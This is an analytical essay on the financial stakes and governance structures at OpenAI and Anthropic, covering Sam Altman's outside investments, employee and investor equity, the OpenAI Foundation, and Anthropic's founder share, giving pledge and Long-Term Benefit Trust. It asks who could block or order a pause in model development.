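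Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million on the day the company went public in 2024. In May of that year, OpenAI agreed to a $200 million data and content partnership with Reddit, and Altman took part in the negotiations. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman answered that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He described the arrangement as "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

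Most people would not call negotiating a deal and then leaving the vote to others recusal. The negotiator shapes the price and decides which options the board sees. However, Altman did not hide the conflict from the board, which knew about it and chose to accept it. He had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, so the Reddit deal is evidence of how OpenAI handles conflicts, but not of his reasons to avoid a pause now.

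Even strict recusal would not address the conflict of interest that matters most in a decision to pause training a model. Recusal applies to one transaction at a time, and a pause is not a transaction with Helion or Cerebras. Altman could recuse himself from every contract with both companies and still help decide how fast OpenAI grows, which determines how much power and computing it needs. He told the court that "a huge percentage" of his time goes on securing energy and computing, so he could not do his job if he had to recuse himself from every decision that affected demand for electricity.

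Some of Altman's influence doesn't depend on OpenAI's decisions. A person familiar with the discussions told Jin and Clark that Altman asked SoftBank, the Japanese investor, to put money into Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Helion (2025) later listed a SoftBank fund among its new investors. An investor in SoftBank's position has an obvious reason to keep OpenAI's chief executive happy, and the Helion investment needed no vote at OpenAI. The account of Altman's request rests on one unnamed source, and SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits.

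Selling the Helion stake would remove the conflict, though finding a buyer for a third of a private fusion company could take years. A blind trust, in which an independent manager controls a person's investments without telling them about the trades, would help less than usual because Altman would know that it probably still held a stake this large.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from outside investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI presented the fund as its own, but Altman legally owned the entity that controlled it. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, that the arrangement was meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. In March 2024 he handed control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

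If OpenAI's account is right, the fund gave Altman control without a share of the profits, so a pause would not have cost him any money through it. The dispute was about disclosure. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, said the following year that he had not told the board he owned the fund. If so, the board could not have known to ask him to recuse himself over it.

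Jin and Clark reported that Altman's investments contributed to his dismissal because some directors felt they knew too little about them to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The board that took over created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and strengthened its policy on them, but it has never published the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy covers decisions about the pace of development.

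### Official inquiries and Altman's defence

Two groups of officials took up the matter in May 2026. On 8 May, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about whether nonprofits' money was being used to inflate the value of companies their executives held stakes in. He asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, both by 22 May. He also mentioned Greg Brockman's financial ties to Altman. In the letter, Comer relied on press reports and disclosures from the Musk trial, and did not accuse Altman of breaking any law.

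Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. In a passage quoted by the West Virginia Attorney General's Office, they alleged that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's filings especially closely before it sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of those shares, because many invest through pooled funds that would include OpenAI once it was listed. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that they also wanted conflicts and executives' transactions on the public record.

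Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor, called Altman "transparent" in his testimony and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions. Helion also said Altman had recused himself, and that he left its board so the companies could explore working together.

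The dates also partly support Altman. He backed Helion years before OpenAI needed power on this scale, so he can't have invested to profit from contracts that nobody had yet imagined. That argument is a weaker defense of the funding proposal, which he made when he already owned a third of Helion. OpenAI does need large amounts of electricity and computing, and a chief executive with no investments might have signed similar contracts, but it is hard to tell whether that executive would have chosen Helion.

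Neither inquiry had produced a publicly reported finding by early December 2026, and the SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's letter. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing by the end of June. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio. The SEC's staff can question a company about a confidential draft before investors see it, so they may already have raised the issue in private.

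If OpenAI goes public, US rules will require it to disclose significant dealings with companies in which Altman has a material interest. It won't have to list his investments in companies that have no dealings with OpenAI, even if those investments would also lose value in a pause.

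## Who at OpenAI does hold equity, and could they block a pause?

Altman has no OpenAI shares of his own that could lose value in a pause, but most of the people he would need to carry one out do. The investors who pay for OpenAI's computing power and the nonprofit that controls the company also own shares.

In spring 2026 investors agreed to put $122 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The table shows roughly what the main holders would lose if that valuation fell by a tenth.

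| Holder | Approximate value of stake | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | $213 billion | $21 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Microsoft | $197 billion | $20 billion |
| Greg Brockman | $30 billion | $3 billion |

*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, an account of the OpenAI president's testimony in May 2026, put the employees' share at about 25%, which probably includes his own. The Foundation's figure comes from Quartz (2026). Microsoft's figure is an estimate, which assumes that it still held its October 2025 stake of roughly 27% when the new investors came in and the existing shares were worth $730 billion.

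Outside investors can't appoint OpenAI's directors, so their influence over a pause comes from their money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the spring round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. A long pause could delay both, and OpenAI would then get the $35 billion late or not at all. Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Nvidia also makes the chips that OpenAI's models run on, so a pause could hurt it as both a shareholder and a supplier.

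### Greg Brockman

Brockman told the court in the Musk trial on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had never invested his own money in OpenAI, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company, half the percentage that Bloomberg said OpenAI considered giving Altman in 2024. Park (2026), in *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*, estimated his whole fortune in September at only $25.5 billion, still much more than Altman's.

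During the same year, Brockman took over one part of the company after another as other executives left, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who drew on reporting by The Verge. He took charge of products after Fidji Simo, who ran them, went on medical leave in April. A reorganisation then gave him almost all of the commercial side. By late August he was running OpenAI day to day and reported only to Altman. In September he was the public face of the launch of Astra, then OpenAI's newest model (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

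If Altman ordered a pause, Brockman would therefore have to carry it out, and he would lose about $3 billion for every 10% the pause took off OpenAI's value. In the previous section's example, Altman himself would lose about $420 million from a long pause.

Brockman also has financial ties to Altman. He testified that he had a stake in Helion and owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, including at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. In 2017 Altman gave him a percentage of the Altman family office, which manages Altman's personal wealth. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reported that the stake was worth $10 million at the time. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, heard about it from Altman and warned Musk in an email that Brockman might therefore have "a greater allegiance to Sam." Musk forwarded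 the email to Brockman with two question marks. When Musk's lawyer pressed him at the trial on whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

The family office stake probably has little effect on whether Brockman would want a pause. Even if it had grown fiftyfold since 2017, it would be worth $500 million, a sixtieth of the value of his OpenAI shares. The stake matters more to whether he would stand up to Altman. Brockman chaired OpenAI's board until November 2023, and part of a chairman's job is to judge the chief executive.

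### Brockman's journal and his reply

Musk's lawyers based much of their case about Brockman's motives on his private notes. In September 2017, while OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to set up a for-profit company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that the judge quoted the line in the January order that sent the case to trial. Musk's lawyer Molo also brought up a $100,000 donation to OpenAI that Brockman had never made. Molo asked why Brockman had not given most of his stake to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

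Brockman replied that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission." According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026), he also said that when he received the stake in 2018 there was no sign OpenAI would ever succeed financially, and that he and his colleagues had built the company through "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left. Asked whether the $30 billion conflicted with his duty to humanity, he said it did not, and that OpenAI had created the best-funded nonprofit in history.

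The journal entry is good evidence that Brockman cared about becoming rich, because he wrote it for himself and had no reason to exaggerate. It is much weaker evidence that money mattered most to him, because Musk's lawyers picked it from a long set of notes, and Brockman had left his job as chief technology officer of Stripe, a fast-growing payments company, to help start a nonprofit. His answer in court is also consistent with money mattering to some extent. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost the case later that month, but the verdict doesn't settle what motivated Brockman.

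Someone who puts the mission first can still be biased by money. Deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to continue with usually takes judgement, and a person who stands to lose $3 billion may overestimate the case for continuing. But Brockman would still have $27 billion after a loss of that size, far more than the sum he wondered about in 2017.

### Employee share sales

OpenAI's employees have been able to sell some of their shares without waiting for a stock market listing. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cited an estimate by The Information that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, paying employees more than $9 billion by June 2026. The four sales below account for most of the money.

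| Sale | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed February 2024 | About $1 billion planned | $86 billion | Not reported |
| Late 2024, to SoftBank | $1.6 billion agreed | About $157 billion | Not reported |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | More than 600 |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Not reported |

Fortune (2024) reported that in the 2024 sale to SoftBank, each current employee could sell up to $10 million of stock, while former employees were guaranteed sales of only $2 million. OpenAI raised the limit to $30 million for the October 2025 sale. About 75 people sold the full amount, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Together they received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The other sellers averaged around $8 million.

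Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion in October 2025, so employees could have sold more than they did. Some who kept their shares may have expected the price to rise, which it did. In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Another sale of that kind would depend on the company having cash to spare, which it might not have during a pause.

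A researcher with $30 million in the bank from these sales can afford to support a pause, or to resign over safety. But employees as a group have received only about $16 billion in cash, and still hold roughly 13 times that in shares. The October 2025 sale was also open only to employees who had held their shares for at least two years. Under a rule like that, a pause could come just before a newer employee's first chance to sell.

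Employees can make a pause difficult without a vote, by leaving. In 2025 Meta was offering some AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Fortune described share sales as a way for OpenAI to keep its staff. If OpenAI paused alone and its share price fell, its rivals could hire the people it would need to resume.

### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board learned how much power the staff had when it dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Four of the six directors made the decision. Three of them, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders with no equity. The fourth was Sutskever, the chief scientist, who could hold shares as an employee. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company within hours.

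Brockman's 2026 testimony suggests that OpenAI wasn't enforcing the rule Fortune described in 2023, which barred any director from having a financial interest. If he received his stake in 2018, he owned equity while he chaired the board.

When Altman was fired, employees were weeks away from a chance to sell shares. Thrive Capital was leading a group of investors who planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the deal in doubt. If the roughly 770 employees had been the only sellers and had sold equal amounts, a $1 billion sale would have brought each about $1.3 million.

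Within days, about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought Altman back. He returned late on Tuesday 21 November. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the share sale was then set to go ahead. It closed the following February at the planned valuation of $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

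These events fit the theory that employees were protecting their money, but there are other explanations:

- **Loyalty to Altman.** Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that some signers could have lost the right to stay in the country if they had quit. People do not usually take that risk for a manager they dislike.
- **The board's poor explanation.** Employees learned that their chief executive had gone without learning what he had done. In 2026 Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, gave an example of the kind of evidence they never saw. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Some employees might have backed the board if they had heard this in 2023.
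- **Microsoft's job offers.** Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman over the weekend to lead a new research group, and said it would take OpenAI's other staff at their existing pay. This made the threat to quit much more believable, and much cheaper to carry out.

Money alone can't explain everything the staff and Brockman did. A mass departure to Microsoft would have made OpenAI's shares nearly worthless, so employees who threatened to leave and cared only about their shares must have been bluffing or expecting Microsoft to make up the loss. Brockman also resigned before anyone knew whether the staff would support Altman.

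Loyalty to Altman can't explain every signature either. Murati had raised concerns about him before the dismissal but still signed the letter. So did Sutskever, three days after he voted to remove Altman. People may have signed to stop the company from collapsing, whatever they thought of its chief executive. The share sale gave nearly all employees the same reason to want the crisis to end quickly, which helps explain why more than nine in ten signed. It probably made the revolt larger and faster, but a smaller revolt might well have succeeded too, given Microsoft's offer and the board's silence.

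The directors in 2023 were not trying to pause development, so the episode only indirectly tests whether they could have. A board that paused a model for clear safety reasons, with Altman's support, would benefit from his popularity. A pause that Altman opposed would probably unfold more like the events of 2023, and employees now have much more to lose, since OpenAI is worth about ten times what it was then.

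### Who can order a halt now

Altman can stop a project or delay a release as part of his ordinary job, unless the board overrules him. The board can also order a halt. If it refused to, the OpenAI Foundation could replace the directors.

OpenAI also agreed to safety terms with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the October 2025 restructuring in court. Under the terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security matters. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the two.

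The terms also confirmed the powers of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The terms require him to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Altman left the committee in 2024.

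The committee's clearest power is over releases. It would find it harder to pause training, because the terms do not spell out a power to stop training in the same way. This matters because OpenAI could obey an order not to release a model while still using it internally, including to build the next one. If the committee wanted training to stop and the company's directors disagreed, it would probably need the Foundation's full board to threaten to replace those directors.

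Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever blocked a release, because its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders have no record to judge it by. The attorneys general could sue OpenAI if it broke its promises, but they can't order a pause themselves under these terms. A lawsuit would probably take far longer than a decision about a new model.

Shareholders have no vote on whether OpenAI pauses, but Delaware law lets holders of at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares sue directors who fail to balance the interests the law protects. Brockman's stake would be large enough, as would Microsoft's. But a suit against a genuine safety pause would be hard to win, because the directors could cite the rule requiring them to consider only the mission.

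Shareholders' practical power is much greater than their legal power. Employees can resign, investors can refuse to provide more funding, and Brockman could argue against the pause from inside the company. None of them could legally overrule the Foundation. But in 2023 the nonprofit's directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, and they gave in to pressure and agreed to reinstate him within five days.

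### Is the Foundation disinterested?

The Foundation is supposed to be the body that can put safety ahead of money, yet almost all of its wealth is OpenAI stock. It held $140.2 billion of shares at the end of 2025, so a 10% fall in their value would have cost it $14 billion. That is about 340 times the roughly $41 million it gave away that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation plans to give much more in future, but a $14 billion loss would still be more than half of the $25 billion it has promised for health research and protection against AI's risks.

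The Foundation could be keener on growth than an ordinary shareholder, because its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. A pause that let rivals overtake OpenAI could make the warrant worthless while the Foundation's ordinary shares kept much of their value.

The Foundation's interest still differs from Brockman's in an important way. If OpenAI's shares double, Brockman becomes $30 billion richer, but the Foundation's outside directors make no money personally. They would gain influence and prestige from running a larger charity, but that is a much weaker temptation than money of their own. OpenAI also says the Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which in principle favours caution. A charity with that purpose should be willing to give up a great deal of money to prevent a disaster.

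However, the Foundation can regard money as part of its mission. Taylor wrote that OpenAI would pursue the mission through both the business and the Foundation. A director could therefore sincerely argue that a pause would harm humanity by taking $14 billion away from medical research. Directors must consider only the mission, which rules out considering shareholders' profits but doesn't clearly rule out this argument.

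The two boards also share most of their members. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that has criticised OpenAI, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Foundation has more legal power than that suggests, since it could dismiss Altman from the company's board. But directors who have approved OpenAI's plans on one board may find it hard to overrule them on the other.

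The Foundation could reduce its financial conflict by gradually selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. Its right to appoint the company's directors doesn't depend on how much stock it owns, so it could sell most of its stake and remain in control. Selling quickly would be difficult while OpenAI is private, and a large sale could lower the price of the Foundation's remaining shares. The Foundation would also give up future gains, which a board that expects OpenAI to keep growing may not want to do. Anthropic's trustees don't face this choice because they have no financial interest in the company.

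## What do Anthropic's founders own, control and promise to give away?

Unlike Altman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a direct stake in his company. The stake is worth several times Altman's whole fortune, and Amodei has promised to give most of it away. He and the six other founders also control most shareholder votes through a special share.

### Seven nearly equal stakes

The founders left OpenAI in January 2021 and still own nearly equal stakes in Anthropic. The share counts below come from the company's October filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The last column shows the value of each founder's remaining shares after the November stock market listing, at the offer price of $83.

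| Founder | Role | Shares before the listing | Value of remaining shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 million | $20.0 billion |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 million | $19.9 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | $19.8 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 million | $19.8 billion |
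| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 million | $19.8 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 million | $19.7 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 million | $19.0 billion |

Each stake is about 1.4% of the company. The counts include about 2.8 million stock options and restricted stock units per founder, and the values are slightly too high because they ignore the options' exercise price. People often call Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since it began, a co-founder too, but he has no part in the founders' special share, and the filing's ownership table leaves out his stake.

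A pause would cost all seven founders about the same amount of money, so Amodei could not get a second opinion on whether to pause from a co-founder with little to lose.

Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reported. The seven founders' sales total 23,648,646 shares, exactly the number Anthropic said existing holders had sold, so no other existing holder sold in the offering. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, thought the sales looked bad because the price soon fell below $83, but he accepted that nobody can tell why the founders sold. The sales are weak evidence of their motives, because each founder sold less than 2% of his or her shares, and by early December the price had risen enough that the same shares would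 have brought about $400 million.

After the sale, Amodei had about 237.3 million shares. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), which drew on coverage of the final prospectus, gave a higher range of 239 to 242 million per founder. Its figures may include some shares that founders can vote but no longer own.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of Amodei's 237.3 million shares |
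|---|---|---|
| Spring, last private funding round | $58.90 | $14.0 billion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $19.7 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $26.5 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $19.4 billion |
| 4 December | About $120 | About $28.5 billion |

The last price is based on a Fortune report that the shares were then about 45% above the offer price. Amodei's stake had grown by about $9 billion in ten days, a gain more than twice Altman's estimated fortune.

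Amodei's pay is trivial compared with his stake in Anthropic. He received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. That is far more than OpenAI pays Altman, but an eight-cent drop in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of Amodei's stake by the same amount.

### The giving pledge

Amodei set out the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic repeated the pledge in the October filing, stating that each founder had promised to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable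 windfall*, valued the combined pledges at $112 billion at the offer price, or 80% of what the seven founders held before selling any shares.

The pledge is not legally binding. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, found that Anthropic describes the promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give, how large each gift will be, or who will receive it. Without a deadline, a founder could keep the shares for decades and still say they intended to give them away.

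Amodei has already given about 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, to donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity; the donor permanently gives up ownership but can recommend which causes the charity should support. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the documents attached to the filing include agreements with two charities under which Amodei still votes these shares. If the shares count towards his pledge, he has delivered a little over 2% of what he promised. The money may also take years to reach anyone who needs it, because the law sets no minimum annual payout for donor-advised funds.

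It would be unfair to read much into that 2%, because the founders had no public market for their shares until November and have been under a lock-up since. The lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling soon after a listing, lasts for up to a year from 18 November 2026, though Tangermann reported that the founders can sell up to 29% of their holdings once Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027.

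### What a pause would cost Amodei

Suppose that Anthropic announced a pause and its share price halved. At the offer price, Amodei's loss on paper would be:

237.3 million shares × $41.50 = $9.8 billion

If he later gave away 80% of his remaining shares, most of that loss would fall on the causes he supports.

| | Starting from $83 | Starting from $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on paper | $9.8 billion | $14.2 billion |
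| Part lost by the causes he supports | $7.9 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Part lost by Amodei himself | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |

If Anthropic's shares fell by a tenth from the offer price, the same fall used above for OpenAI's shareholders, Amodei would lose about $2 billion on paper, but only about $390 million personally if he keeps his pledge. Altman lost about $420 million in the earlier example of a long pause at OpenAI. The two figures are close partly by chance, because that example used invented falls in the value of Altman's outside holdings. Still, if Amodei keeps his pledge, his personal stake in avoiding a pause could be of the same order as Altman's, even though he owns billions of dollars of shares in his own company and Altman owns none in OpenAI.

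Amodei can take back his promise, so a sceptic might not give him full credit for it. If there were a one in four chance that he would keep everything, he would personally bear 40% of the loss on average (the 20% he has not pledged, plus a quarter of the other 80%). If the price then halved from $83, he would lose $3.9 billion on average.

Amodei would suffer all these losses only if the price were still down when he sold or gave away the shares. He might not mind a fall that investors reversed within a year, particularly as the lock-up stops him from selling most of his shares in the meantime. A pause that let rivals take Anthropic's customers permanently would cost him much more.

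### Does the pledge remove the motive?

A donor who cares what his money achieves has a reason to protect it even if he will never spend it on himself. This weakens the simplest argument for the pledge, which is that people have no reason to protect money they will never spend. Pollard reported that Kaplan has recalled a car journey he and Amodei took as doctoral students, during which they discussed how to find out which charitable causes do the most good. To someone with that interest, the $7.9 billion lost by charities could matter more than the $2.0 billion he would lose himself, because a good health charity can nearly always use more money, while a billionaire soon has little left to buy.

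If a $10,000 donation saved one life, the $7.9 billion would have saved 790,000 people, and a sincere donor would be right to count their deaths as a harm of the pause.

But the same donor should also count the lives a pause might save. About 8 billion people are alive, and 790,000 is roughly one in ten thousand of them, so a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would make up for the lost donations. By contrast, a shareholder who cared only about money would not accept a halved share price unless it removed a risk of ruin above one in two.

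If Amodei's pledge is sincere, he therefore still has a reason to want a high share price, but he must weigh it against the harm AI could do to everyone. He can't do so precisely, because nobody can measure a 0.01-point change in the risk of extinction. A founder who would rather carry on can easily decide that a pause would achieve nothing because competitors would keep going. The money charities would lose in a pause gives him a respectable reason to decide this, and could give the OpenAI Foundation's directors the same reason.

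The pledge also doesn't reduce the founders' motive to have more money to give, since donors like to choose where their money goes. Sataua noted that the founders could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, which would let them keep a say over the recipients. Someone with $20 billion to give has far more influence over which problems get attention than someone with $10 billion.

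Anthropic's own giving also grows with its share price. In October it announced the Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cited a report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50. At $120, the shares were within 4% of that price. Another 2% of the company would then be worth about $42 billion, and a pause could delay that gift for years. About half of Anthropic's staff have also joined a programme for donating shares, so a pause would shrink both the savings and the planned gifts of many employees.

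### The founders' controlling share

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from a single Class F share, which they hold through a private company called the Founder LLC. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained its rules:

- The Founder LLC casts the vote as a majority of the founders decides. If they can't reach a majority, the vote follows the way the holders of ordinary Class A shares have split.
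- Issuing new stock does not reduce the 50.1%.
- The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days.

Amodei can't use the share alone. While all seven founders are in the LLC, he needs three others to agree with him, and one of them could be his sister Daniela. If one founder left, the remaining six could split three to three, and public investors would then decide the vote.

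To stay in the LLC, a founder must keep at least 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the listing. For Amodei that is under 5 million shares, worth about $390 million at the offer price. If all seven gave away their shares above that minimum, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic would then have leaders with a lot of power and fairly little money at stake, as Altman's supporters believe OpenAI already does.

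The Class F share could protect a pause from investors who oppose it. At most listed companies, such an investor could buy shares, win over other shareholders and replace the directors. At Anthropic, that investor could buy every share on sale to the public and still lose the vote. Two of the largest outside investors, Amazon with 14.6% and Google with 13.4%, hold a class of shares with no votes on general matters, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

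But the founders can use the same votes to protect a decision to keep going. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy might want Anthropic to pause, because an AI disaster would damage its other investments, but the fund could not force a pause. The structure leaves much of the decision to seven people with about $20 billion or more each at stake, rather than to outside shareholders, some of whom might be more cautious.

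Votes also don't protect Anthropic from pressure by suppliers and lenders. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A pause that held back sales might therefore make money harder to get just when Anthropic needed it. Zinner pointed out that such rights are not evidence that suppliers have used them to pressure the company. Anthropic could probably afford a pause of several months, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, and about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026. Its commitments over the longer term, however, come to roughly $900 billion.

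### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders' 50.1% is enough to elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through a single Class T share, though one of its choices needs additional approval. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out Anthropic's plan for the trust to elect a gradually growing number of directors. The trust has had the right to elect a majority of directors since February 2026, and that right has no expiry date.

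The trust has five seats, and four were filled when Anthropic listed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. The trustees would lose no money from a pause. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and shareholders have no say.

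The trustees can elect and remove directors, and a majority of the board can set the company's strategy or replace its chief executive. A trustee who wanted a pause would therefore have to find directors willing to order one. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly.

Critics have long doubted whether the trust could defy shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written well before the listing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. The 2026 filings clarified some of this. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders would presumably take part through the separate class of stock they receive, Class E, which has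 votes only on certain matters.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is weakest in the disputes where its independence would matter most. Trustees with no financial stake might want a pause that the founders and staff opposed, and nearly everyone able to overrule them would own shares. In 2023, OpenAI's employees quickly united against its directors and threatened to resign. Anthropic's employees might not need to make that threat if they could help overrule the trustees as shareholders.

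The table sets out how some disagreements might end.

| Who wants a pause | Who opposes it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and the trust's directors | Public shareholders | The pause goes ahead, though shareholders can sell or sue |
| Amodei | The trust's directors | The board can overrule or dismiss him |
| The trust's directors | Founders and most employees | The board can order a pause, but its opponents may be able to overrule the trust |
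| Public shareholders | Founders and the trust's directors | No pause |

Mowshowitz also described the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' careers in health, security, economics and physics fit that description. They may be good at spotting a badly run company, but they would probably have to rely on others, including Anthropic's own staff, to tell them if a model was too dangerous to develop further.

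### What Anthropic tells investors

On the first page of the October filing, Anthropic warns investors that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and sets out its directors' duty to balance profit against the mission. Elsewhere it says that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Buyers of the stock were therefore warned that the company might give up some profit for its mission, and that shareholders would have little chance of preventing it. Anthropic says the founders have control because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", Reuters reported.

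Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. American investors can sue a company that misled them about its risks, so if Anthropic's leaders seriously expected to make a costly pause on their own, they had good reason to say so plainly. A plain warning would also have made the pause easier to defend later. The softer wording is some evidence that they did not expect to pause, though not strong evidence, because a company selling $93.5 billion of stock also has an obvious reason to sound like a normal business.

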